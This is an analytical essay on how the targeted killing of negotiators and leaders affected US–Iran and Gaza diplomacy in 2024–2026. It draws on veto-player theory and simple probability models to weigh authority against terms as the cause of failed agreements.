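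A negotiator in a third country is protected mostly by the host state's rights. Bombing a house in Doha infringes Qatar's sovereignty whoever is inside. Some lawyers would excuse such a strike under the "unwilling or unable" doctrine, which lets a state hit an attacker on foreign soil if the government there will not or cannot stop the attacks. Just Security's *Striking Hamas in Qatar* presents the doctrine as a response to real gaps and conflicts in the law. The doctrine fits poorly when the host is a mediator that has let the enemy in so that the two sides can talk. A Lieber Institute article that considers Haniyeh's short stay in Tehran leans against extending the doctrine to every country a target passes through.

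### Putin's promise about Zelensky

In March 2022, nine days after Russia invaded Ukraine, Israel's then prime minister, Naftali Bennett, flew to Moscow to try to mediate. He said in a 2023 interview that he had asked Vladimir Putin whether Putin intended to kill Volodymyr Zelensky, and Putin had promised not to. Bennett made him repeat the promise, then called Zelensky on the way to the airport. By Bennett's account, Zelensky asked him whether he was sure, and later filmed himself in his office saying he was not afraid.

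The story rests on Bennett's memory. Ukraine's foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, warned people not to believe Putin. In May 2024, Ukraine's security service said it had broken up a Russian plot to kill Zelensky that involved officers of the state guard. Zelensky had filmed himself in the streets of Kyiv before Bennett's trip, so Putin's promise cannot have brought him into the open.

The promise had no visible effect on the talks. Russian and Ukrainian delegations kept meeting that spring but did not reach a settlement. The promise was also an odd bargaining move, because Zelensky could benefit from it without signing anything. A leader concedes more when a deal makes him safer than fighting on would. A promise that holds during the war removes that reason to sign, though it also keeps alive a leader who can sign.

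### Talks as cover

Israel killed Haniyeh in Tehran on 31 July 2024, in the middle of the Gaza talks. Qatar's prime minister, Mohammed bin Abdulrahman Al Thani, asked publicly how mediation could succeed when one side killed the other's negotiator. Hamas chose Yahya Sinwar to replace Haniyeh as leader. Mediators had been able to meet Haniyeh in Doha, but Sinwar was in Gaza's tunnels and sent his answers by courier. Hamas did not attend the next round of talks in mid-August, and a ceasefire followed only in January 2025. The killing probably slowed the talks, but it is hard to say by how much because they were already stuck on where Israeli troops would stay.

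The link between talks and attack was closer in 2025. The United States and Iran had been negotiating over Iran's nuclear programme since 12 April, with Oman as mediator, and were due to meet again in Muscat on 15 June. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, and one of its first strikes hit the home of Ali Shamkhani, an adviser to Khamenei who oversaw the talks. He survived, despite early reports that he had been killed.

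Iran had some warning, because Trump's 60-day deadline for an agreement had just passed. But a meeting scheduled for two days later suggested that the deadline had slipped. Israeli officials later told the news site Axios that the public signs of American reluctance were deliberate, and were meant partly to keep the people on Israel's target list from moving. Those officials had an interest in implying that Trump had been with them all along. If their account is right, the scheduled meeting helped Israel in much the same way as the hacked cameras did, by making its targets' movements easier to predict.

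Iran pulled out of talks, and direct negotiations with Washington did not resume until February 2026, nearly eight months later. This was the longest interruption among these episodes.

### Doha, and the ceasefire that followed

On 9 September 2025 Israeli aircraft bombed a building in Doha where Hamas's team was discussing an American ceasefire proposal. Israel had announced its approval of the proposal only hours earlier, according to L'Orient Today (2025). Kutty (2025), in *Israel, Qatar, and the Limits of Self-Defense*, adds that Qatari and American mediators were meeting a few hundred metres away. Sharon (2025), in *Striking out*, reports Qatar's position that Israel had known the Hamas leaders were there and had even requested their presence.

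The strike killed five people connected with Hamas and a Qatari security officer. Six UN human rights experts described the five as members of the negotiating team and condemned "deceptive assassination attempts" on the other party's negotiators (United Nations, 2025). The Arab Center for Research and Policy Studies in Doha calls them only "Hamas-affiliated figures", and Hamas said its top leaders, including chief negotiator Khalil al-Hayya, had survived. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk (2025), told the Human Rights Council that the attack was a blow to mediation around the world, and did not qualify this by the talks' chances of success. Middle East Eye's *After Israel's strike, will Qatar continue Gaza mediation?* (2025) raised the worry that future mediators will hesitate to offer a venue.

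A Gaza ceasefire nonetheless began on 10 October, 31 days after the strike. Benjamin Netanyahu had claimed that hitting Hamas's leaders in Qatar could help end the war, arguing that they were comfortable abroad and blocked every deal. The timing gives that claim some support, because the leaders had just learned that they were not safe in Doha, and fear might have made them more flexible.

Other facts fit poorly with this interpretation. Hamas had said in August, before the strike, that it accepted an earlier version of the mediators' proposal. Its delegation to the final talks in Egypt included al-Hayya, so the deal depended on a man Israel had tried and failed to kill. Hamas was also under pressure in those weeks from Israel's offensive in Gaza City and from Turkey, Egypt and Qatar.

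The clearest change after the strike was in Washington. The White House said it had learned of the attack only when the missiles were in the air, though the Arab Center cites reports that Netanyahu briefed Trump shortly beforehand. Trump said he was "very unhappy". On 29 September, the day Trump announced his plan for Gaza, Netanyahu apologised to Qatar's prime minister by phone from the White House. Two days later Trump signed an order that treated an armed attack on Qatar as a threat to the United States.

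The strike stopped the talks for a few weeks and gave the mediator a new guarantor. It may well have hastened the ceasefire, but chiefly by angering the United States, the only government that could press Israel to accept it. If the strike had killed al-Hayya, Trump might have been just as angry, but Hamas would have had to find a new chief negotiator and agree on his instructions before it could respond.

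The ceasefire did not make everyone on the Hamas side safe either. Israel has continued to hunt those it holds responsible for the 7 October attacks. An article on that campaign in Just Security explains that wartime targeting rules can still apply after a ceasefire.

### Were talks live in February 2026?

Accounts differ on whether diplomacy was still under way when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Talks had resumed on 6 February, with Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner representing Trump. The delegations met in Geneva two days before the attack. Afterwards, Oman's foreign minister, Badr Albusaidi, spoke of progress and said technical talks would follow in Vienna the next week. Trump said on 27 February that he was not happy with how the negotiations were going.

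As far as a negotiator's safety is concerned, the talks were still under way. Neither government had broken them off, the mediator expected another meeting, and Iran's representatives had reason to plan for one. Washington may already have given up on the talks, since it had already planned the attack and the news of Khamenei's morning meeting changed only the hour. Trump may have been sincere when he complained about Iran's offers, but that did not amount to telling Iran that the talks were over.

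Bombing had now ended two rounds of negotiations with Iran in less than nine months. An invitation to talk is normally mildly reassuring, but Iranian officials had grounds to treat the next one as a warning.

Israel then killed people whom the Americans had hoped to deal with. Israeli air strikes killed Ali Larijani, Iran's top national security official, and Kamal Kharazi, a former foreign minister, while both were involved in the negotiations, according to *U.S. officials believed Israel was plotting to kill Iranian negotiators* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026, reprinted from the New York Times). Israel's defence minister, Israel Katz, had stated the policy in March: "no one in Iran has immunity" (*How does US-Israeli strategy of decapitation fit into international law?*, Washington Examiner, 2026). Amos Guiora, a former Israeli military legal adviser, told the same outlet that a state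 needs a workable strategy behind any decision to kill someone.

When contact resumed in late March, Pakistan, Egypt and Turkey carried the messages, and Araghchi and Ghalibaf were the officials to reach. The attack had set diplomacy back about a month and changed both the mediators and the people they could call.

### Four or five days off the list

Military planners use the term "withhold" for a target they deliberately leave off a strike plan. Araghchi and Ghalibaf became withholds in the last week of March 2026. The Wall Street Journal reported on 25 March that they had been taken off the list of officials to eliminate for up to four or five days while Trump explored high-level talks. The Jerusalem Post, relaying the Journal, described the list as American and Israeli. Mediators wanted a meeting within a day or so, according to Report's *US, Israel temporarily remove two Iranian officials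 from target list* (2026), but officials thought the odds of success were low.

A Pakistani source gave Reuters a fuller version, which appears in Arab News' *Israel took Iran's Araghchi, Qalibaf off hit-list on Pakistan request* (2026). "The Israelis had their coordinates and wanted to take them out," the source said. According to the source, Pakistan told Washington that if these two were also killed, there would be nobody left to talk to, and Washington asked Israel to back off. The Journal's report did not mention a Pakistani role, and Pakistan had an obvious interest in claiming credit. The New York Times later heard from an American official and a Middle Eastern one that Washington had learned that at least Ghalibaf was on Israel's list and had asked Israel to refrain. Israel's military declined to comment, according to Gulf Daily News' *Israel removes Araqchi and Qalibaf from hit list*.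 The accounts disagree about whose list it was and who prompted the request, but they agree that two senior Iranians were targeted and that the plan to kill them was suspended to allow negotiations.

An exemption of a few days offers little safety. Suppose, for illustration, that a negotiator on the target list has a 5 percent chance of being killed each day. His risk over 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79 percent. Exempting him for five of those days lowers it to 1 − 0.95²⁵, or about 72 percent. The exemption matters only if he expects it to be renewed. He then has a personal reason to keep the talks going, but not necessarily to finish them, since his protection might lapse when they end.

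Being spared can also harm a negotiator at home, because colleagues may wonder why the enemy has left him alive. Denys Kireyev, who sat on Ukraine's side at its first talks with Russia in February 2022, died within a week in the hands of Ukraine's security service, which reportedly suspected him of treason. In Iran, a member of parliament, Mohsen Zanganeh, felt the need to insist in late April that Ghalibaf and Araghchi had risked their lives, and that this was "a real sacrifice, not political maneuvering".

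The exemption did not lead to an immediate meeting. Iran called the American proposal excessive, and Araghchi said he had no intention of holding talks. But Pakistan kept carrying messages, and the two governments agreed to a two-week ceasefire on the night of 7 April. Nobody has said publicly whether the exemption was renewed after its four or five days, but both men survived and were sent to Islamabad.

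### The journey to Islamabad

Ghalibaf and Araghchi were to meet the US vice-president, JD Vance, in Islamabad on 11 April. The fullest account of the trip, a New York Times report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, relies mainly on unnamed Iranian and American officials. Iranian security officials feared that Israel would use the journey to kill one or both men and wreck the talks. Through Pakistan and Qatar, they asked the United States to guarantee that Israel would carry out no covert operation against the delegation. The report does not include the answer.

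Pakistan gave the Iranian delegation protection that did not depend on an Israeli promise. Its fighter jets met the Iranian aircraft at the border and escorted more than 70 people to Islamabad. The government had emptied the hotel where the talks took place, sealed the district around it and deployed more than 10,000 police and other security personnel. An Israeli attack on that delegation would have meant a fight with Pakistan, a nuclear-armed state, while the American vice-president was in the same building.

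The talks lasted 21 hours and ended without a deal. Pakistani jets escorted the Iranians only as far as the border. As Ghalibaf's plane flew on toward Tehran, Iran's security forces warned those on board that Israel planned to attack the plane and that two Israeli fighters had entered Iranian airspace from the direction of Iraq. They made an emergency landing at Mashhad, in the north-east, and the delegation drove about eight hours to the capital. Mahdi Mohammadi, an adviser to Ghalibaf who was on board, confirmed the account on social media.

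None of this proves that Israel meant to shoot the plane down. The warning came from Iranian intelligence, and Iranian officials had good reason to be nervous after Israel had killed hundreds of their colleagues. According to the officials, Ghalibaf had been pulled from rubble after Israeli strikes in both the 2025 and 2026 wars. The Americans have not published evidence either. They have said only that they believed Israel might be plotting against the two men, and that the worry grew once negotiations started in April. Israel's embassy in Washington declined to comment.

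The sides in Islamabad disagreed over the Strait of Hormuz and the nuclear programme, and the threat came after the meeting, so it did not decide the outcome. Iran did not send a delegation to a second round later in April, but the spokesman who explained why complained that Pakistan was biased towards Trump, not that the journey was dangerous. Ghalibaf and Araghchi flew to Qatar in late May and to Switzerland in June to see Vance again. The danger made their travel slower and more expensive, and its lasting effect was to give Pakistan and Qatar a part in guaranteeing their safety.

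The two presidents avoided this problem with the memorandum of 17 June, which Trump signed at Versailles and Masoud Pezeshkian in Tehran. The ceasefire broke down on 8 July. On 1 September, a plane bringing Pezeshkian and Araghchi home from a summit in Kyrgyzstan landed at Rasht, near the Caspian coast, instead of Tehran, and waited several hours while US forces bombed targets in six provinces. Gooya News, a Persian-language site, attributed the diversion to security, but Iran's state news agency gave no reason.

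### When an ally is the spoiler

In the spring of 2026 the United States wanted an agreement with Iran, but Israel had reason to dislike any agreement that was likely to emerge. Israeli officials and commentators regarded the June framework as a disaster because it left the Iranian government, its allied militias and much of its missile programme in place, and might bring the government billions of dollars. An ally that dislikes the likely terms can try to sabotage the talks, and can do so more easily if it has already located the negotiators.

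The main risk to the ally is angering its patron. Suppose a deal would leave the ally worse off by 0.2 than no deal, and killing the chief negotiator has an even chance of preventing it. Killing him is then worth 0.1 to the ally, so it will hold back only if it expects the patron to impose a penalty greater than that. If the ally can hide its role half the time, the penalty when it is caught has to exceed 0.2. This is presumably why the Iranians asked for a guarantee against covert operations in particular, and why an American request for restraint is worth more when Israel expects a penalty for ignoring it.

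A strike by an ally also damages trust in its patron, even if the patron had no part in it. Suppose Iran puts the probability that Washington is negotiating sincerely at 0.6. It thinks Israel would attack the negotiators with probability 0.2 if Washington were sincere and trying to prevent an attack, and 0.6 if Washington were secretly content to let one happen. After an attack, Iran's estimate that Washington was sincere falls to 0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.24), or one third. The Iranians had particular reason to suspect collusion, since American intelligence had helped Israel kill Khamenei two days after a round of talks.

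In response, the United States asked other countries in the region to warn Iran that Israel might target Araghchi and Ghalibaf. The warning was meant to protect the two men, but it was also evidence of good faith, because a government involved in a plot would be unlikely to reveal it. By giving it, the United States also admitted that it could not be sure of controlling Israel, which makes American promises about Israel less reliable.

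A dangerous ally arguably helps its patron, which can tell the other side to sign while it can still restrain the ally. This works if signing makes the negotiators safer. If the ally objects to the deal itself, the threat to them may grow once they sign, which would discourage them from signing.

No Israeli strike hit the Iranian negotiators after the April talks began. Perhaps there was never a plot, or perhaps American pressure, Pakistani escorts and the warnings prevented a strike. A comparison with Doha suggests that the timing of the pressure mattered. In 2025 Trump expressed displeasure only after the missiles were fired, and al-Hayya survived because they missed him. In 2026 Washington objected beforehand, when it wanted the two negotiators alive. No one has reported a similar exemption for Larijani and Kharazi, with whom Washington had also hoped to negotiate.

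## Who can commit Iran after the strikes of 2026?

Araghchi and Ghalibaf survived the strikes and negotiated with Vance, but negotiators can end a war only if their own side does what they agreed to. Between April and September 2026, Iran accepted a ceasefire, its president signed a memorandum with Trump, and Vance brokered a provisional peace agreement. All three broke down. By October, Trump and Vance were both saying they did not know who made the decisions in Tehran.

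They may be right, and the killing of so many Iranian officials may be the reason. But the two governments also disagree about uranium enrichment, as they did when Ali Khamenei was alive and nobody doubted that he made the final decisions.

### Choosing a leader under fire

On paper, the supreme leader can commit Iran on his own. The constitution gives him command of the armed forces and the power to declare war and peace. The Supreme National Security Council, which the president chairs, sets defence policy, but its decisions take effect only once the leader confirms them. The president commands neither the regular army nor the Revolutionary Guard, and parliament has to approve the treaties he signs.

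When Iran's supreme leader dies, the 88 clerics of the Assembly of Experts choose his successor. Until they do, the president, the head of the judiciary and a senior jurist act in his place. Israel bombed the Assembly's headquarters in Qom in early March, before the clerics had chosen a successor to Khamenei. If the members had been inside, the strike might have done more lasting harm to Iran's ability to make peace than killing Khamenei did. With too few clerics left to elect a lawful successor, the Revolutionary Guard would probably have installed a leader, and his rivals could have disputed both his right to rule and any deal he made.

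The Assembly of Experts met online and named Mojtaba Khamenei supreme leader little more than a week after his father's death. In civil wars, talks are more likely after a rebel group chooses its new leader this way, and by that standard Iran's succession favored talks. But Khamenei has ruled from hiding ever since.

### Three agreements in six months

On 5 April Pakistan proposed a 45-day truce. Iran rejected it and sent back a ten-point plan that also covered sanctions, war reparations and the fighting in Lebanon. Iran released several slightly different versions of the plan, and the Persian text did not match the English. Two days later Trump accepted a two-week ceasefire, calling the plan a workable basis for talks, and Araghchi announced that Iran agreed. A state television presenter read a written statement in Mojtaba Khamenei's name telling Iranian forces to stop firing for the time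 being, while another message in his name promised revenge.

Both sides broke the ceasefire many times, but Iran and Israel did not exchange fire again until June, so Iran's missile forces mostly followed the statement for two months. Trump had also said that Iran would open the Strait of Hormuz immediately, but by 9 April ships still could not get through. According to one report, Iran had lost track of the mines it had laid there. If so, it could not have cleared the strait at once even if everyone had obeyed the order.

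The talks in Islamabad on 11 and 12 April failed. Michigan Public's *No Deal* (2026) reported that Vance blamed Iran for refusing an "affirmative commitment" not to seek a nuclear weapon. Iran's ten-point plan had included a promise not to acquire one, so the two sides presumably disagreed over what Iran would give up to make that promise believable. On 21 April Trump extended the ceasefire indefinitely but kept the US naval blockade of Iran.

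The two presidents signed their memorandum on 17 June. It left the nuclear programme and other hard issues for later and gave them 60 days to reach a lasting agreement or extend the interim one, according to *Uncertainty hangs over timing of US-Iran peace talks as Switzerland meeting scrapped*, a Reuters report in Marianas Variety. The day before the signing, Ynet's *CIA questions Iran’s commitment to Trump deal* (2026) reported that American intelligence agencies doubted Tehran would make the main nuclear concessions.

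Within a day, Vance dropped a trip to Switzerland for the first round of follow-up talks. Reuters' *US-Iran peace talks called off, clouding prospects for lasting truce* (2026) reported that Khamenei had signalled the talks would not be easy. The delegations later met at the Swiss resort of Bürgenstock on 21 and 28 June. On 8 July Iran attacked commercial ships in the Strait of Hormuz to assert its sovereignty there, and the fighting with the United States resumed.

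The 60 days ran out in mid-August without a deal. Ben Ari (2026), in *The US-Iran battle of attrition*, blames a rushed attempt to issue a document and writes that White House officials knew the deadline would be missed. Pakistan kept trying, and after talks in Tehran in late August its officials claimed significant progress on avoiding further escalation and reopening the strait, according to Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV (*Pakistan reports ‘significant progress’ in Tehran talks to salvage Islamabad MoU*, 2026). In September Vance brokered the provisional peace agreement, which quickly collapsed (Bogage, 2026, *In interview, US Vice President Vance says Iran must cut enrichment*).

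Mediators then started again with much the same people. Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir, met Araghchi and Pezeshkian on 20 October, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian officials meet with Pakistani army chief Munir over mediation efforts*. In early November an Iranian team returned from Qatar with a draft agreement to study. By early December nobody had announced a deal.

### A committee and a general

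In July, after the memorandum had collapsed, Araghchi told an Iranian news site how Iran had made its decisions. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran FM reveals security committee led nuclear talks*, he said that a six-member committee of the Supreme National Security Council decided "on the spot, because it was difficult to communicate with the top". Its members included Pezeshkian, Ghalibaf, Araghchi and the council's secretary, Mohammad Bagher Zolghadr. The other two remain unnamed. Araghchi thought that only a few people had seen the new leader.

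Iran set up the committee under Ali Shamkhani after the 12-day war of June 2025 to handle the nuclear question, and it became a negotiating committee under Ali Larijani. Both men are now dead, yet the committee went on to agree terms with the United States. In this it resembles the FARC's secretariat, which could lose its leader and keep negotiating. The strikes did change the committee's link to the Supreme Leader, who under the constitution has to confirm the decisions of the Supreme National Security Council. Araghchi said the committee's approvals followed the council's procedure, so its members either had the Supreme Leader's approval in advance or were guessing at what he would accept.

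The hunt for Mojtaba Khamenei explains much of the difficulty of getting a commitment from Iran. Suppose a written question takes three days to reach him by courier and his answer takes three days to come back. Negotiators could then have gotten answers to at most ten successive questions in the 60 days allowed after the June memorandum, and to none during the 21 hours of the Islamabad talks.

He can get around the delay by giving his negotiators limits before they leave, but fixed limits get in the way of trades, a common problem when people negotiate on someone else's behalf. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that his instructions allow a pause in enrichment of no more than five years, and the Americans offer to release twice as much frozen money in return for seven. Both governments might prefer that bargain to no deal, but the delegates would have to turn it down or send a courier.

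A second account of Iranian decision-making comes from the Wall Street Journal, which reported on 13 June that Ahmad Vahidi, the Guard's new commander-in-chief, had often overruled Araghchi and Pezeshkian during the war. The report's sources were Arab, Iranian and European officials, according to a summary by the Chinese news site Ifeng. Araghchi and Pezeshkian wanted a quick preliminary deal before the American blockade of Iran's oil trade wrecked the economy. Vahidi wanted to rebuild Iran's military deterrent first and to protect Hezbollah. Arab mediators said he made a deal with Washington depend on Israel ending its war in Lebanon. He also pushed the negotiators to protect Iran's missile stocks and to demand the release of frozen funds with no ban on spending them on the military.

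The clearest example of Vahidi's influence is the missile attack on Israel on 7 June. More moderate officials wanted to hold off, for fear of losing the deal with Washington. Vahidi persuaded the Supreme National Security Council to back the attack, and Iran and Israel exchanged fire for the first time since the April ceasefire. Because he acted through the council, he changed what the government would commit to without destroying its authority to commit, as he would have by firing against orders. Pezeshkian signed the memorandum ten days after the attack.

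These accounts come from people with a stake in them. Mediators who want a quick deal have reason to blame the man who is slowing it down. Menahem Merhavi, a researcher on Iran, told The Jerusalem Post that Araghchi's interview looked like an attempt to win support for his position and direct criticism at the Guard. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, took the same remarks as evidence that Khamenei had played little part in decisions for months.

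The contest over who can commit Iran is not simply between diplomats and soldiers, since Ghalibaf once commanded the Guard's air force and Zolghadr was a deputy commander of the Guard. Pezeshkian has kept invoking the leader. In early July he defended the talks as consistent with the post-Khamenei leadership's line (Times of Oman's *Pezeshkian defends US negotiations, affirming alignment within Iran's Post-Khamenei leadership framework* (2026)). In November he claimed that Mojtaba Khamenei had delegated "certain special powers" to the government to help it end the war by negotiation (Dunya News' *Mojtaba Khamenei empowers Iranian govt to negotiate with US* (2026)). He did not disclose what the powers were, and Radio Farda, an American-funded Persian broadcaster, asked whether the claim was true.

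On 7 December Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, described a much tighter system. Xinhua's *Iran's atomic chief says nuclear talks not authorized by supreme leader* (2026) reports him saying that negotiators follow the decisions of a committee of the council, which first submits the issues to the leader, who has the final say. He said nobody negotiates without explicit permission and a defined framework. On nuclear talks, he said, "we do not have such an order" (Naharnet's *Iran nuclear chief says supreme leader has not allowed nuclear talks* (2026)).

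Araghchi, Pezeshkian and Eslami could all be telling the truth. Khamenei may have let the committee improvise on the ceasefire, shipping and the order of future talks, and given Pezeshkian more freedom on those matters in November, while reserving the nuclear programme for himself. If so, someone can commit Iran to stop shooting, but its negotiators cannot commit it on the nuclear programme, which Washington cares about most. Eslami runs that programme and would be glad to keep it out of the talks, so his word on what the leader has forbidden isn't conclusive either.

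### Washington loses track

In an interview on 5 October, Vance said that any agreement would have to include a "meaningful" reduction in Iran's enrichment capacity, and that he would not accept assurances of a later one. He also said that Washington was unsure how Tehran makes decisions. A government that can't tell whether the other side will keep an agreement has good reason to ask for a reduction it can verify. But a committee that can't reach its leader will find that demand harder to meet, since dismantling equipment is a much bigger step than promising to discuss it.

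An Iranian official replied within two days that Tehran would "never" give up enrichment and that the two countries had not negotiated about the nuclear programme, according to International Business Times' *JD Vance Called on Iran to Make Nuclear Concessions* (2026). Vance had asked for a reduction and the official refused abolition, which leaves some room for compromise. But the denial of any nuclear negotiations is odd if the memorandum was supposed to start them. Either the meetings at Bürgenstock never reached the subject, or somebody in Tehran did not want to admit that they had.

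Trump told a campaign rally in Ohio on 12 October that the killing of Iran's leaders had perhaps been excessive, because "we don't know who the hell we're dealing with anymore". The Jerusalem Post's *US struggles to negotiate with Iran as leaders killed in strikes* reports his claim that nobody wanted to be president of Iran.

Presidents rarely concede in public that their own strikes have made peace harder. The remark was also convenient three weeks before the midterm elections, because it blamed the failure of the talks on having hit the enemy too hard. Iran did have a president, who had signed a document with Trump four months earlier. Trump knew the names of the people he was dealing with, but he lacked a reason to think that their agreement would settle anything.

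### Counting the people who can say no

The political scientist David Cunningham developed the best-known account of how veto players affect wars. In *Veto Players and Civil War Duration* (2006), he assembled monthly data on the parties to civil wars since 1945 and found that wars with more veto players last longer. He counts a party as a veto player only if it has its own aims and is strong enough to keep the war going even if everyone else settles. He argues that each additional veto player shrinks the set of deals acceptable to all and makes it harder to know what the others will accept. It also gives each party a reason to hold out to be the last to sign, when its consent is worth most.

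Suppose each person whose consent Iran needs has an 80 percent chance of accepting a given American offer, independently of the others. The chance that all of them accept is 51 percent if there are three people and 26 percent if there are six. Colleagues on a committee talk to each other and face the same blockade, so their answers are not independent, and the real chance of agreement should fall more slowly as the number of people grows.

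The member who will concede least matters most, because that member sets the limit for everyone. George Tsebelis, who brought the idea of veto players into the study of legislatures, made a related point about parliaments, where a new party changes nothing if its position lies between those of existing veto players.

By Cunningham's strict definition, most of Iran's six committee members are not veto players, because they can't carry on a war by themselves. The foreign minister, for example, can't. Vahidi might qualify, since the Guard has some 200,000 members, and Khamenei qualifies as long as the Guard obeys him. Cunningham studied governments and rebel armies with separate organisations, so treating two men within one state as separate players stretches his findings. Still, the mechanisms he describes are recognisable in Iran. Vahidi's demands about missiles and frozen funds look like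 conditions for a consent that the others needed. In the spring of 2026 the United States also had to judge a new leader, a new Guard commander and a new secretary of the security council all at once, with no record of how any of them bargained in his post.

The link to Lebanon did even more to multiply vetoes. Once Iran made peace conditional on an end to the fighting there, Israel and Hezbollah, neither of which signed the memorandum, could each delay an agreement between Washington and Tehran by fighting on. In the later *Blocking Resolution* (2010), Cunningham found that civil wars last longer when outside states join in with aims of their own, and Israel's part in the American war with Iran fits that description fairly well.

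### Would the deals have failed anyway?

Iran's factions are much older than the strikes. In a recording leaked in April 2021, Mohammad Javad Zarif, then foreign minister, complained that the Guard's needs had repeatedly come before diplomacy and that its general Qassem Soleimani had shaped foreign policy. His complaint sounds much like the reports about Vahidi, but Ali Khamenei could settle such disputes then. In early 2025 Khamenei publicly opposed talks with Washington, but he reportedly changed his mind after advisers warned him that war and economic crisis could bring down the state. Talks began that April. The strikes removed Khamenei and left his successor too hard to reach to overrule the factions quickly.

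The strikes also changed who leads one of the factions. Saeid Golkar, a specialist on Iran's security forces quoted in the Journal's report, said that Vahidi's background was mainly in intelligence and that his lack of wartime command experience was almost unprecedented in his post. He attributed Vahidi's rise to the deaths of more capable and less controversial commanders. According to Ynet's *Pushed missile fire on Israel, complicates Trump deal* (2026), Vahidi is wanted over the 1994 bombing of the AMIA, a Jewish community centre in Buenos Aires.

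The confusion over who can commit Iran may be deliberate. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling argued that a negotiator can gain from having limited authority, because he can't be pressed for concessions he has no power to make. A foreign minister can say, for example, that he would sign but the general won't allow it. The several versions of the ten-point plan, the denial that nuclear talks had ever taken place and the undisclosed special powers could all serve this purpose. In mid-June Iran disputed the timetable for signing and warned that it had not signed the draft, but it signed a few days later.

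Some of the evidence doesn't fit the idea that Iran is staging its confusion. After the memorandum had collapsed, Araghchi admitted to an Iranian audience that the top leadership was hard to reach, which embarrassed his own government and could win nothing from Washington. Khamenei's isolation is a precaution against a real danger. Feigning confusion would also have been a poor tactic by the autumn, because the Americans were concluding that there was nobody worth talking to. Most likely, Iranian negotiators face real limits on their authority and exaggerate them when it helps.

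Israel's opposition did hold up the talks. Israel had been left out of them, distanced itself from the accord and kept fighting Hezbollah (Prothom Alo's *US-Iran peace talks in Geneva called off, clouding prospects for lasting truce*). In June, Iran delayed sending its delegation to Switzerland because of Israeli strikes in Lebanon, according to reports in Ynet's *Vance delays Switzerland trip to lead new US-Iran nuclear talks* (2026), though the White House blamed logistics. But on 19 June Israel and Hezbollah agreed to extend their own ceasefire (Scripps News' *Israel, Hezbollah agree to extended ceasefire after US-Iran talks are called off* (2026)), and the delegations met two days later. In July the US-Iran truce broke down over shipping, a dispute in which Israel had no direct part.

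The nuclear dispute is the strongest rival explanation, and the 2025 talks come close to testing it. The United States and Iran negotiated about enrichment between April and June of that year, while Ali Khamenei was alive, in good contact with his negotiators and able to overrule anyone, but they had not reached agreement when Israel attacked. Iran offered to lower its enrichment for a time in exchange for money and oil sales. Washington, by one account of Trump's letter, wanted all enrichment to stop, and Shamkhani, who would later head the committee, dismissed Trump's hopes of controlling the programme as a fantasy. If those talks stalled with Khamenei in charge, his death is not needed to explain why the two countries failed to agree on the same question a year later.

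The earlier talks are an imperfect test of how much the leader's isolation mattered. The 2025 talks lasted only two months and ended because of a war. In 2015, under the same leader as in 2025, Iran accepted strict limits in an agreement that let it keep enriching at a low level, but reaching that agreement took about 20 months from the interim deal of November 2013. The June memorandum allowed 60 days to settle the same subject plus sanctions, with a leader who could be reached only on paper. Negotiators would probably have missed the deadline even if he had been in an office in Tehran.

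### Authority or terms?

If a deal fails because the person who accepted it lacked authority, we should expect his own soldiers to ignore him or his superiors to disown him. If it fails over terms, the negotiators should have the authority to commit their sides but want incompatible things.

Iran has at least partly kept the agreements it made after the strikes. Its missile forces largely kept to the April ceasefire. Pezeshkian signed the memorandum in June, the available reports don't suggest that Khamenei or Vahidi repudiated it, and the delegations began the follow-up talks. Japan's cabinet, by contrast, could not agree to surrender in August 1945 until the emperor intervened.

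The attack on shipping in July is the hardest case to classify. Because Iran's military command is dispersed, local commanders could conceivably have acted without approval, which would be a failure of authority. But the government did not disown the attack as a mistake, and it had been demanding sovereignty over the strait since March. The presidents had signed a document meant to reopen the strait without agreeing on who controlled it. The attack therefore looks more like the result of a dispute over terms that both sides had postponed. The quick collapse of the September agreement fits either explanation.

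Iran also had trouble knowing what the Americans wanted. On 6 March Trump demanded unconditional surrender, and on 23 March he said he was very willing to make a deal. A committee that has to get a leader's approval by courier would struggle to keep up with such changes.

Over the year, Iran's new leadership has agreed to steps it could reverse, such as a pause in firing or a timetable for talks, but not to ones it couldn't easily undo. A lack of authority would produce this pattern, because a committee unsure of its mandate will avoid irreversible steps. Distrust would too, because even a leader with complete authority might refuse to give up enriched uranium to a government that has bombed Iran during two sets of negotiations. On the public evidence, the lack of terms both sides would accept accounts for more of the failure than the lack of someone able to sign. The killings made both problems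 worse by slowing the signing and removing people who might have found such terms.

### The case for killing hardliners

By November the Trump administration was debating whether to kill the veto players, Iran's senior hardliners. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration debates strikes on senior Iranian leaders* relays an NBC News report of 24 November, which cited a US official and a person familiar with the discussions. Supporters argued that such strikes could help end the war by putting more pressure on the remaining leaders. Opponents said that they could harden Tehran's position and damage American credibility in later talks. Some military leaders warned that they would put American officials at greater risk.

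There is a case for killing a leader who blocks a settlement. Suppose Washington wants at least 0.50 of the disputed prize. If one veto player in Tehran would concede up to 0.55 and the others would concede at least 0.75, replacing him could widen the bargaining range from 0.05 to 0.25. Angola's rebels made peace six weeks after government troops killed the man most likely to refuse it. Vahidi seems to have won his arguments by persuasion and personal standing, which a successor wouldn't automatically inherit.

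But the supporters' argument holds only if the Americans know who is blocking a deal, his successor is more willing to compromise, and the survivors keep negotiating. As an invented example, suppose the chance of a deal this winter is 20 percent without a strike. A strike that removes the real obstacle and brings in someone more willing to compromise raises it to 50 percent. Any other result lowers it to 10 percent, because Iranian negotiators trust Washington less. If the Americans have an even chance of identifying the right man and an even chance of getting a more willing successor, the strike succeeds one time in four, and the chance of a deal is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.20, the same as without a strike. If they have only a 30 percent chance of identifying the right man, the chance of a deal falls to 16 percent.

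Trump had told a crowd six weeks earlier that he did not know whom he was dealing with, so an even chance seems too high. The record on successors is also discouraging if Golkar is right that earlier strikes cleared the way for Vahidi. The refusal to give up enrichment does not seem to be one man's position, because Ali Khamenei's government held it in 2025, and an unnamed senior official and the head of the atomic agency have both defended the programme since then.

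Killing the hardliners could also weaken the people it was supposed to help. If American strikes killed Ghalibaf's rivals but not him, any concession he then made would look like something he gave in return for being spared, and the Guard's remaining officers would have less reason to carry it out.

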